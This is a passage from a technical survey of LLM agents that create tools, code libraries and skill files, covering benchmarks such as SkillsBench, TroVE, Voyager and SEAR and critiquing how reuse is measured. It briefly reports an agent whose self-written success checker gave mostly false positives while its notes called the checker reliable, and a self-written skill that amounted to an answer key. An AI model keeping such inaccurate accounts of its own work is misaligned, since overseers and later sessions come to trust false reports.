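The reminders appear to account for almost the whole benefit, although they add only about one tool for every three problems. The gap between 76% and 62% is only seven problems, however, so it could be due to chance. Chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time if the full version gained eight problems and lost one, or 6.5% of the time if it gained nine and lost two.

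The results on all 500 problems show how misleading the small set can be:

| Model | Change on 50 problems | Change on all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 60% → 58% | 59.8% → 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 60% → 68% | 65.0% → 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62% → 76% | 70.6% → 75.4% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gain on the small set is almost three times its gain on the full set. GPT-5 mini shows a loss on the small set but a gain on the full set. The finding about reminders comes from the small set alone, so it is a reasonable guess that still needs a larger test.

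### How capable the tool maker has to be

GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, solved 22 of the 50 problems (44%) with mini-SWE-agent but only 7 (14%) with Live-SWE-agent, a drop too large to be luck. Even if no problem was solved with both, a + b would be 29, and the difference of 15 would still be well above the limit of 10.6. The size of the drop is less certain, because *SWE-ABS* reports that GPT-5 nano solves 34.8% of all 500 problems with only a command line, so the 44% was probably lucky. Xia and colleagues read the model's attempts and found that it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

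GPT-3.5 had shown a similar limit in 2023. In LATM, it never made a valid tool for logical deduction, object tracking or scheduling in five attempts at each, while GPT-4 succeeded three, four and three times respectively. Most of GPT-3.5's functions failed because they worked only on the three examples in the prompt. Much newer models still do this on harder assignments. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which programming agents build other agents on request, found that these agents often fit their work to the visible cases and fail on new ones.

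Using a tool takes less ability than making one, but it still takes some. Cai and colleagues gave the scheduling tool GPT-4 had written to four older GPT-3 models. The largest solved 62.9% of the problems with it, the next two solved 59.1% and 23.2%, and the smallest solved none.

LATM's division of labour, in which a strong model makes tools and a weaker one uses them, still works with newer models. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Tool Illusion* with agents that operate websites. GPT-5 mini wrote tools in advance for common actions on each site, such as searching, and five models then attempted tasks with and without them. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, GPT-5 nano improved from 24.4% to 28.6% and Mistral Large from 35.3% to 40.2%. GPT-5 mini gained nothing from its own tools (46.2% and 46.0%), and the stronger GPT-5 fell from 52.9% to 50.9%.

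Lou and colleagues also varied which model wrote the tools. On one site, GPT-5 mini solved 38.6% of the tasks without tools, 33.3% with tools it had written itself, and 43.0% with tools written by GPT-5. They conclude that such tools mainly pass ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. This is hard to reconcile with Live-SWE-agent, where strong models seemed to gain from tools they had written themselves. One possible reason is that an agent writing a tool during a task can use what it has just learned about that task. Another is that the web tools had to suit many different tasks.

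### Newer models

Prompting a current model to make tools seems to add little when the agent already has a command line. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, and used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of office work. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, such as screening job applications against a list of requirements. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. One version of the agent had only a command line, while the other also had a prompt that encouraged it to make tools and a folder that kept them available for later tasks.

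With the folder, the average score changed by −1.6 percentage points on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.3) and by −0.2 points on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +2.0). The upper ends of both intervals are below the gains of 3 to 5 points in Xia and colleagues' main results. The agents used the tools in more than half of the tasks, but scored no better on those tasks than with the command line alone. Agents with the folder also used more tokens in three of the four combinations of model and test.

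Saving programs under a name may have changed little because the models were already, in effect, writing a small program at each step. On TheAgentCompany, a typical command-line call by agents without the folder contained four commands, and 94% of calls joined commands together or used other programming features. In this experiment, unlike Live-SWE-agent's, the tasks were office work, the tools also had to serve later tasks, and the agent received no reminder after each step. The experiment shows that newer models don't get the benefit on every kind of work, but it leaves open whether they would still get it when fixing software faults.

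For software faults, Kim and colleagues provide indirect evidence from their own runs of Live-SWE-agent. They measured what share of the functions changed in the correct repair were also changed by each agent. The average was 45% for Live-SWE-agent and 68% for SWE-agent, a difference they attribute to SWE-agent's specialised edit command. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to self-made tools. With GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and one of the Qwen models, in between 58% and 68% of its failures Live-SWE-agent changed most of the right functions but wrote the wrong repair, which a better search tool could not have prevented.

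Human-designed software has also lost some of its advantage over a bare command line, at least for the largest models. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro in Codex CLI than in a command-line agent, while GPT-5.4 scored only 4 points higher. The small GPT-5.4 nano still gained about 15 points from Codex. Codex differs from the command-line agent in its prompts and control logic as well as its tools, so the tools may account for only part of these gaps.

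Some newer agents make tools without a reminder. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that operates desktop programs and websites entirely through the command line, and observed the strongest models writing their own tools and reusing them within a task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 67.9% of the possible credit with a file system for its own files and 55.5% without one. The agent also kept its notes and intermediate results in those files, so the 12.4-point difference reflects the value of notes and tools together.

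*Mem²Evolve* (2026) reports the largest effect, for an agent that creates both tools and specialised helper agents. Without tool creation, the agent's score on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, fell from 76.3% to 21.7%. GAIA questions often require searching the web or reading unusual files. The steep fall suggests that the agent had few other tools for such work, so the comparison may be closer to one between having tools and having none. The loss was about 1 point or less on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. It was 10 and 13 points on two mathematics competitions, but each has only 30 problems, so these losses amount to three and four problems.

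## Libraries of generated code, and whether their contents are reused

Live-SWE-agent loses its tools when it finishes a repair. An agent that keeps its tools needs a library, a way to decide what to store, and a way to find it later. The best-known early example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft and saved the programs that worked. Later researchers checked how often such agents reuse stored functions. Agents almost never reused them in mathematics, but often did in some recent work with simulated robots.

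### Voyager: saved programs in Minecraft

Minecraft players gather materials and make tools from them, progressing from wood to stone, iron and diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, gave GPT-4 a set of basic commands, such as mining a block or crafting an item, and told it to discover as many different things as possible. The model received the state of the game as text, and its weights stayed fixed. Voyager repeats six steps:

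1. GPT-4 proposes a goal. Its prompt lists the player's possessions, surroundings and health, along with the goals it has already reached or failed to reach, and asks for something new that isn't too hard.
2. GPT-3.5 writes a short suggestion for reaching the goal. The software converts this suggestion and the latest feedback from the game into a vector, as RAG does with a question, and retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions have the most similar vectors.
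3. GPT-4 writes a function in JavaScript. It can use the basic commands and the retrieved programs, and its instructions ask for code that later functions can call.
4. The software runs the function and adds any error messages and messages from the game to the prompt.
5. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the player has reached the goal. If not, it suggests a correction, and GPT-4 rewrites the function. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another goal.
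6. If the goal has been reached, GPT-3.5 describes the function in words, and the software stores the function under the vector of that description.

In one case, the game reported that making sticks required two more planks, and GPT-4 added code to get them. In another, the function tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe after reading the error message.

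Stored functions can call earlier ones. A function for making an iron pickaxe could call one that smelts iron, which could in turn call one that mines the ore. GPT-4 then has to write only the new part.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. That result is now of historical interest, but the comparison with a version that had no library is still instructive. These are the average numbers of rounds each version needed, with the number of successes in three attempts:

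| Goal | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| First wooden tool | 6 (3 of 3) | 7 (3 of 3) |
| First stone tool | 11 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) |
| First iron tool | 21 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) |
| First diamond tool | 102 (1 of 3) | Never |
| Diamond pickaxe in a new world | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword in a new world | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket in a new world | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
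| Compass in a new world | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

The library made little difference to the first tools, when it was still nearly empty. For the last four goals, Voyager started in a new world with no possessions but kept its library, which saved about 11 rounds per goal on average. If building the library took a full run of 160 rounds, it would save that many rounds after about 15 such goals. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts at these goals without Voyager's functions and succeeded in 4 with them.

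Other parts of Voyager mattered at least as much as the skill library. Without the second copy of GPT-4 to judge success, it found 73% fewer items, and with randomly chosen goals it found 93% fewer. The comparisons don't show how often a new function called a stored one. GPT-4 may sometimes have benefited just from seeing examples of working code.

### TroVE: import, create or skip

Voyager can tell from the game whether a function worked. Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, built a library for questions about mathematics, tables and images, where the system has no such feedback and never sees the right answers. For each question, a model writes 15 programs, five in each of three modes:

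- Import: the model sees the library and solves the question with functions from it.
- Create: the model writes a new helper function and a program that calls it.
- Skip: the model ignores the library and uses only the basic functions available from the start.

The software runs all 15 programs, discards those that fail and picks the most common answer. If two answers are equally common, it chooses the program with the fewest operations. If the chosen program contains a new function, that function goes into the library. For example, a function could calculate a rate of change from a table, so that later programs can call it instead of including their own code to find the right rows, subtract and divide.

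Every 200 questions, TroVE deletes the functions that it has used fewer than λ times, where

λ = ½ · log₁₀(n)

and n is the number of questions so far. After 200 questions λ is about 1.15, and after 10,000 it is 2, so throughout that range a function needs two uses to survive. Pruning made the libraries 74 to 90% smaller. On one set of table questions, TroVE ended up with 10 functions, while a version that wrote new helpers for each question produced 3,175. A small library also limits the utility problem that Minton described.

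*EvoSpatial* (2026) describes a more cautious form of pruning, for an agent that answers questions about spatial relations. Its active library holds at most 16 generated functions. A new function stays on probation until it has two recorded helpful uses, and the agent sees at most two functions on probation at a time. The software archives functions instead of deleting them, so the agent can still retrieve them.

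On 3,201 competition problems from the MATH dataset, TroVE answered 20% correctly, compared with 12% for the same small model, CodeLlama, without a library. Its programs were also easier for people to check. Six people judged whether answers to 100 table questions were right. They took an average of 17.5 seconds and were correct 87% of the time with TroVE's programs, compared with 25.5 seconds and 77% with programs that used only basic functions. They judged programs with one-off helper functions as accurately as TroVE's but took 30.7 seconds, perhaps because each one introduced something unfamiliar.

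### Web agents that turn clicks into functions

Tasks on websites often repeat the same sequences of actions, such as searching for a product. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, built an agent called ASI that turns such sequences into functions. It begins with basic actions like clicking a link or filling in a field. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the model looks for potentially reusable parts of the solution and writes them as Python functions.

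In one task, the agent had to count how many of a shop's reviews contained the word "satisfied". It clicked "Marketing" and "All Reviews", typed the word into a search box, clicked "Search" and reported two. The model wrote one function that opens the reviews page and another that searches it for any word.

The agent then has to repeat the task with the new functions. The software replaces the original clicks with calls to them and removes every step after the last call, including the final message, which would give the right answer even if the functions did nothing. The functions enter the library only if the model judges the second attempt successful, the agent has called at least one of them, and every call has changed the page. New functions passed this test only 15.6% of the time.

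With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ASI solved 40.4% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, compared with 36.3% for a similar agent that stored its procedures as text and 32.7% for an agent without a library. ASI's solutions averaged 5.0 steps, compared with 5.6 for the agent without a library.

Most of ASI's advantage over text procedures seems to come from testing. On the shopping site, an agent with untested text procedures solved 32.6% of the tasks. When the researchers converted ASI's tested functions into text, the agent solved 39.0%, nearly as many as the 40.1% it solved by calling the functions directly. Functions have a clearer advantage in long tasks. To change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, ASI needed 4 steps and the agent with text procedures needed 27, while the agent without a library reached the 50-step limit before finishing.

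Some functions also worked on real websites. The product search carried over from a simulated shop to the website of the American retailer Target, but the sorting function did not, because it was written for a drop-down menu and Target uses a sidebar. The agent usually noticed such mismatches and avoided those functions.

The step counts cover only the solutions, not the work of judging attempts, writing functions and repeating tasks, so they don't show whether ASI used less computation overall. *SkillWeaver* (2025) reports a 39.8% relative increase in success rate for an agent that practises on a website before it receives any tasks. Weaker agents gained 40 to 130% from functions that stronger agents had written. This fits Lou and colleagues' finding that web tools mainly transfer ability from stronger models to weaker ones.

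### Looking for a second use

A higher score doesn't show that a system reuses its library. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked the records of TroVE and LEGO-Prover, two systems that had reported better results in mathematics.

LEGO-Prover turns informal proofs into formal ones for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Its prover breaks a proof into smaller claims called lemmas, retrieves related lemmas from a library, and writes the full proof. At the same time, its evolver proves lemmas that the prover has requested and rewrites stored ones to make them more useful.

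The system produced more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them were in the prover's prompt when it solved a problem. Just one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched for lemma names alone, in case the prover had altered the text, they still found only six reused lemmas, each in two solutions.

They then ran TroVE again on MATH. Its final libraries contained 15 functions, not counting imports of standard Python packages, and four of the seven subjects had none. TroVE reused two of the functions in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares once and a test for primes twice. Three reuses in 3,201 problems can't explain a gain of 8 percentage points, or about 256 problems.

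A library might still help indirectly if the model adapts stored code instead of copying it. The researchers tested this for TroVE by switching off import mode and dividing the 15 attempts between the other two modes. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tried, including number theory, where it went from 25.8% to 29.0%.

For LEGO-Prover, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, measured how closely a proof followed a lemma:

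distance = (words to delete + words to replace) / (words in the lemma)

The numerator is the smallest number of changes needed for the whole lemma to appear in the proof, in order but possibly with other words in between. If 15 of a lemma's 20 words already appear in the right order, the distance is 5/20 = 0.25. Retrieved lemmas were closer to individual proofs than other lemmas from the library were, so the prover did use them. But they were no more likely than the others to be close to two different proofs, which suggests that each lemma suited only the problem that had prompted it.

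LEGO-Prover had nevertheless scored higher than a simpler system, Draft-Sketch-Prove, which asks a model to formalise the whole proof and tries again if Isabelle rejects it. The original comparison gave both systems the same number of attempts. It didn't count the work of the evolver, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated that each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much, or 14 times with the reasoning model o3-mini. These are the percentages of problems solved, averaged over three runs:

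| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all test problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% of the problems | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% of the problems | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover's advantage disappears at equal cost. The samples for these two models are small, so the remaining differences between them mean little.

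### How repeated sampling can look like learning

TroVE's gain has a similar explanation. TroVE wrote 15 programs for each problem, but *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found that the system without a library had probably written only one in the original comparison. In the new runs, that system solved 14% of problems with one program each, close to the original 12%. With 15 programs and a vote among the answers, it solved 24%, compared with 22% for TroVE.

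A small example shows how voting can produce such a gain. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of five, and that its wrong answers are all different. With one attempt, it has a 20% chance of being right. With 15 attempts, the right answer wins the vote as soon as it appears twice, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ − 15 · 0.2 · 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 1 − 0.035 − 0.132 ≈ 0.83

The second term is the probability of no right answers and the third is the probability of exactly one.

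In an example with numbers invented to resemble the real scores, a model faces 100 problems. It always solves 11 of them, solves each of another 15 on one attempt in five, and never solves the other 74. With one attempt at each problem, it solves an average of 11 + 15 × 0.2 = 14. With 15 attempts, it solves an average of 11 + 15 × 0.83, or between 23 and 24. Its score rises by almost 10 points even though it learns nothing between problems.

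In practice, wrong answers often agree with each other, which makes voting less effective. In the experiment, at least one of the 15 programs gave the right answer for 43% of the problems, but the vote selected the right answer for only 24% of them all. A better way to choose among the answers could therefore improve accuracy far more than the library did.

Sesterhenn and colleagues also found a mistake in TroVE's code that had lowered its score. The software was supposed to choose the most common of all 15 answers, but it picked a winner in each of the three modes (import, create and skip) and then chose among those winners. An answer with fewer votes overall could therefore win by leading in two modes. After the correction, TroVE solved 25%, 1 point more than the system without a library, which was not a significant difference. With the same number of model calls, TroVE took 148 hours and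 the system without a library took 84.

On three sets of table questions, 15 attempts without a library reached accuracies of 46%, 25% and 15%, compared with the 47%, 21% and 18% that TroVE reported. The new figures each come from a single run, so they only suggest that the explanation also applies outside mathematics.

### Does mathematics offer anything to reuse?

The choice of tasks may partly explain the lack of reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked through the MATH dataset by hand and suspected that its problems are too varied to share many subroutines. Standard Python packages already cover much of what the problems do share.

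Games and websites are more repetitive. A Minecraft player needs wood repeatedly, and almost every task in an online shop involves a search. Functions can also be easier to test in these settings. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, attributes Voyager's success partly to a restricted world in which the agent can run its code and see the result. Sesterhenn and colleagues remained optimistic about agents that carry out long tasks, citing the work on web skills.

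DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own actions, did well on the GAIA benchmark, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues note that it seldom reused those actions. In the office tasks that Mak and colleagues studied, agents often used stored tools but scored no higher. Repetitive work gives an agent more chances to reuse code, but reuse improves results only if the stored code is better than what the model would write on the spot.

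### Direct counts from 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from robotics. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents write control programs for simulated robot arms and save useful functions and notes for later tasks. The hardest set of tasks, RoboLab, has 105 cluttered scenes with instructions such as putting a banana and a Rubik's cube in a bowl.

On the first half of RoboLab, three runs with Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different functions a total of 660 times, or roughly four imports for each program the agent wrote. Sixty-six later programs included a function for gripping a bowl by its rim, which the agent had written in a different simulator after finding that a bowl was wider than the robot's gripper. The functions that carried over to RoboLab were mostly general routines for grasping and movement, while solutions to particular tasks did not transfer.

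Reuse varied greatly between models. About half of Opus 5's RoboLab programs and two-fifths of Kimi K3's imported functions from the earlier simulator, but the share was close to zero for the other three models. Gemini 3.6 Flash called most of its stored functions only once, much as LEGO-Prover had done with its lemmas.

The experiment also controlled for repeated attempts. One version of each agent had no library and spent its whole time on a single session. Another also had no library, but divided the same time into three separate attempts and kept the best. For the four models that completed all the tasks, the success rates on RoboLab were:

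| Model | No library, one session | No library, best of three | Own library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9% | 57.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.9% | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.1% | 6.4% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.3% | 21.1% | 20.3% |

Kimi K3 gained the most. Without a library, its program for the banana task closed the gripper at the wrong angle and failed in all ten tests. The program succeeded in all ten when it used a library function, written for an earlier banana task, that finds the fruit's long axis and pinches across it. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, making three fresh attempts worked at least as well as using a library, although Gemini's difference of less than 1 point is negligible.

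GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result was due to what it had stored. Its library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects and contained few checks on whether the robot had gripped anything. When the researchers gave it Opus 5's library instead, its success rate rose to 60.6%, and with Kimi K3's library it reached 55.7%. The comparison is good evidence that stored code can help, because only the library changed and the model stayed the same. It leaves out the time the other models spent building those libraries.

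Across all five sets of simulated tasks, the library added an average of 12 points when a model's success rate without it was between 30% and 80%. It added 3 points below that range and 1 point above it. Weak models saved little that was worth reusing, while strong ones had little room to improve. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five self-improvement methods with three models on sequences of mixed tasks and found a similar pattern. The benefit did not simply rise or fall with model strength, and no method was best in every case.

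A library can also spread mistakes. In one of the robot experiments, the agent had to practise without being told whether it had succeeded, so it wrote its own function to check. The function reported 699 successes, and 91% of them were false. The agent wrote in its notes that the function was reliable, and every later session used it. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

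Other studies count reuse without fully showing its effect. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) follows an agent that learned to operate GIMP, an image-editing program, and stored 27 procedures. The agent consulted them in 82.4% of its valid runs, and 43.3% of the procedures it retrieved came from a different task. The records don't show whether it followed the procedures it retrieved. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that agents read and cited stored lessons in most of their decisions, often lessons from other types of task, but these lessons were written advice, not code.

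*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which an agent wrote control programs for 20 robot tasks. Its success rate rose from 44.1% without stored skills to 69.1% with 136 of them. The skills all came from tasks other than the one being attempted, so the agent could not simply repeat an old solution.

### What a sound test has to record

A test of a library has to establish that the agent reuses its contents and that the reuse, rather than something else, improves the results. That requires several kinds of record:

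| What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The task that produced each function, and every later task that called it | A function's first use could pass for reuse |
| Whether each later task succeeded | Frequent calls could pass for useful ones |
| All computation, including writing, testing and retrieving functions | Extra attempts could pass for learning |
| The score of the same system when tasks can't share functions | A change in the prompts could get the credit |
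| The average and spread of several complete runs | A lucky run could decide the result |

The last point applies to TroVE, whose original scores were each the best of five runs, and to tasks that a model has repeatedly failed. In Wang and colleagues' robot experiments, agents without a library tried some tasks twice and failed every test. A third run without a library had some success on 22.5% of these tasks. Runs with a library had some success on 32.5%, so the library accounts for only about 10 percentage points of that figure.

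When a function is reused also matters. *TimeSage-EV* (2026) sets out a test in which agents analyse data that arrives in successive periods. A function that an agent saves in one period becomes available only in the next, so it can't affect the answer it was written for. The test compares an agent that has a library with one that doesn't, and gives both the same model, tasks and time limit.

If a test finds no reuse, researchers also need to know whether the agent had any opportunity to reuse code. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose building artificial tasks from a known set of functions, so that researchers know in advance which functions a good library should contain and which later tasks could use them.

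## Skill files written by people and by agents

Voyager and TroVE stored only code. But some of what an agent learns, such as which data source to trust or what to check before sending a report, is hard to express as a function. A skill file can hold written instructions as well as scripts. People and agents write skill files in the same format, so researchers can test both kinds on the same tasks.

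### The Agent Skills format

Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025, and Codex and other programming agents now support it. The format's *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. The file begins with a short header that gives the skill's name (up to 64 characters) and a description (up to 1,024 characters). The instructions follow, in any form. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents, and other files such as templates.

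For the weekly sales reports, the folder might be called `sales-report-converter` and contain a script, `convert.py`, and this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: sales-report-converter
description: Converts weekly sales reports from PDF to a
  spreadsheet with one row per product. Use when the user
  provides a sales report or asks for weekly sales figures.
---

1. Run: python scripts/convert.py REPORT.pdf OUTPUT.csv
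2. Add up the revenue column and compare the sum with the
   total on the last page of the report.
3. If they differ, look for a table that continues on the
   next page. The script sometimes misses its first row.
4. Figures in brackets are returns. Count them as negative.
```

An agent loads a skill in three stages:

1. At the start of a session, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill in the prompt. This takes about 100 tokens per skill.
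2. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md, which should take up fewer than 5,000 tokens.
3. The agent opens or runs the other files only when it needs them.

If a user asks for last week's sales figures, the agent matches the request to the skill's description, reads the four steps and runs the script. Only the script's output enters the context window, so the script can be long.

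Because skills load in stages, unused ones take up few tokens. Fifty skills with 4,000 tokens of instructions each would take up 200,000 tokens if the software loaded them all in full, but their names and descriptions take up only about 5,000. However, the agent has to choose a skill from a sentence or two. The specification therefore advises authors to describe both what the skill does and when to use it, and lists "Helps with PDFs" as a poor description.

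In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, some of them in more than one collection. They could download 767,430, and 60% of these contained only a SKILL.md file, with no scripts.

### How Hermes Agent writes and revises skills

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the company Nous Research, writes skills in this format as it works for a user. An April 2026 copy of its documentation page *Skills System* lists four occasions for doing so:

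- The agent has completed a complex task that took at least five tool calls.
- It has run into errors or dead ends and then found a way that works.
- The user has corrected its approach.
- It has discovered a procedure that wasn't obvious.

The agent can create a skill, replace a passage in one, or rewrite one completely. The documentation recommends replacing a passage where possible.

The agent also revises skills outside the user's conversation. According to Nous Research's documentation page *Curator*, a copy of the agent reviews the recent work about every ten turns. For example, if the sales agent had just tracked down a missing row, the copy might add step 3 to the file above. It can edit any skill, including those that people have written. The edits take effect immediately unless the user has turned on an approval step. Warp, by contrast, tells its customers not to skip approval.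 The software logs each edit with the earlier text, so the user can undo a single change.

A separate maintenance program, the curator, archives skills that the agent has stopped using. By default, it runs once a week, when the agent has been idle for at least two hours. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30. Users can restore archived skills. This applies only to skills that the background review created or that the user has handed over to the curator. Users can also have a model merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default because it typically takes 50 to 100 model calls and can change much of the library.

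The curator assesses a skill only by how recently the agent has used it. Unlike PRODIGY, it doesn't estimate whether the skill helped, so a faulty skill whose description fits many tasks would stay in the library.

### Curated skills on SkillsBench

SkillsBench measures the effect of a skill by having the same agent attempt the same task with and without the skill. Its 87 tasks come from eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task has instructions written by a person, a container with the necessary data, a reference solution and a program that checks the result without using a language model.

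Curated skills come with each task, but the instructions don't mention them, so the agent has to decide whether to load them. The skills must cover a class of problems, not just the one in the test. Automatic checks and human reviewers reject skills that contain the expected output or task-specific file names or numbers.

Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a model with a scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without curated skills. They ran each task three times per condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 pairings improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

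A pairing that already does well has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also report the gain as a share of that room:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI rose from 36.0% to 60.8%, so g = 24.8 / 64.0, or about 39%. Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, rose from 45.7% to 54.1%, so g is about 15%. The gain also depends on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same without skills in Claude Code (43.0%) and OpenHands (42.1%), but with skills it reached 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

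Curated skills helped most where the agent lacked a specialised procedure. One task required comparing a hedge fund's holdings across several reports filed with the US securities regulator. No model succeeded without skills, but agents passed 68.5% of the time with a skill that explained where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare them. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which is well covered in the models' training data.

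On 13 tasks, curated skills lowered the average score by up to 7.4 points. In the runs Li and colleagues examined, some skills led the agent to use a heavier method than the task needed, or software it couldn't debug. Others replaced a direct approach that worked better.

Longer skill files also seemed to help less. The gain was 19.0 points for tasks with the shortest skill files and 0.7 points for the five tasks with the longest. The two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that shortening a file would improve results.

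The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than a user would see in ordinary work. The benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The benchmark's skills are also better than most, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

### Skills that agents write before the task

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write such skills for themselves. In a first session, an agent read the task, looked at the files and wrote one or more skills, with instructions not to solve the task. It could use skill-creator, Anthropic's own skill for writing skills. A fresh session then attempted the task with only the new skills installed. All three pairings did worse than with no skills at all:

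| Scaffold and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The losses range from 8.1 to 11.5 points. Claude even had a higher reasoning setting in these runs than in the runs without skills.

To find the reasons, Li and colleagues read the records of selected runs and found three problems:

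- Agents often ignored the new skills. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned them.
- Writing the skill could get in the way of the task. In Claude Code, both sessions took place within the same run. On a task that involved exporting a 3D scene, the first session produced a correct export but saved it in a temporary folder, because its instructions were not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent had produced an answer.
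- Some skills contained confident mistakes. For a task about a 3D scan, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. Later sessions ran the script without question, and the resulting mass was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres.

The clearest success came on a task about fixing a web page. The agent's file listed the faulty components and every element that the test would check, so it was closer to an answer key than to a reusable skill.

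These findings explain only part of the loss. An unread skill shouldn't lower the score by 11 points, so the results with Codex and Gemini CLI remain largely unexplained. Li and colleagues also chose runs with extreme differences, which may not be typical. In the 3D scan case, the test was partly at fault, and the benchmark's maintainers later changed it to accept the millimetre reading as well.

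In the benchmark's first release (February 2026), self-written skills lowered the average pass rate by only 1.3 points. According to *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model in that version wrote its skill in a single call, from the task's instructions alone. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better with such skills (32.0%) than without them (29.9%). The models and the procedure have since changed, so the larger deficit doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

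### SkillEvolver: practising before writing

In both versions of this test, the agent wrote its skill without finding out whether it worked. Zhang and colleagues let the agent practise first. Their system, also called SkillEvolver, is itself a skill file, with instructions for producing other skills. In the terms of Ren and colleagues, it is a meta-level skill. An agent that loads it goes through these steps:

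1. It writes four different strategies for a practice task and gives each to a fresh agent.
2. It compares the attempts that passed the task's tests with those that failed, and writes a skill based on the difference.
3. A separate session checks the skill for faults, such as file names copied from the practice task.
4. Four more agents attempt the practice task with the skill installed, and the first agent corrects whatever misled them or went unused.

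Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.9% on 83 SkillsBench tasks with the resulting skills, 43.6% with curated skills and 29.9% with no skills. With skills from only one round of practice, it scored 48.2%.

Access to practice tasks alone doesn't explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues gave an automated version of skill-creator the same practice tasks, and its skills reached only 33.9%, although they cost more to produce ($6.97 per task, against $3.92). That version had other model sessions grade its attempts, whereas SkillEvolver used the practice task's own tests. This is a likely reason for the difference, although the procedures also differ in other ways.

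The second round often fixed problems that nobody could have seen by reading the skill. For a household planning task, the first version contained a correct method, but its description didn't prompt the agents to load it, and they failed every test. Changing only the description led them to pass every test. The new description named the benchmark task, though, so it might not help much with similar requests elsewhere.

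SkillEvolver's 13-point lead over curated skills was uneven across tasks. Its skills did better on 24 tasks, worse on 21 and equally well on 38. Most of the lead came from 23 tasks that agents never solved, either with curated skills or with no skills. SkillEvolver's skills reached 40% on these, which adds 0.40 × 23 / 83, or about 11 points, to the overall average.

### The loop in Skill∞

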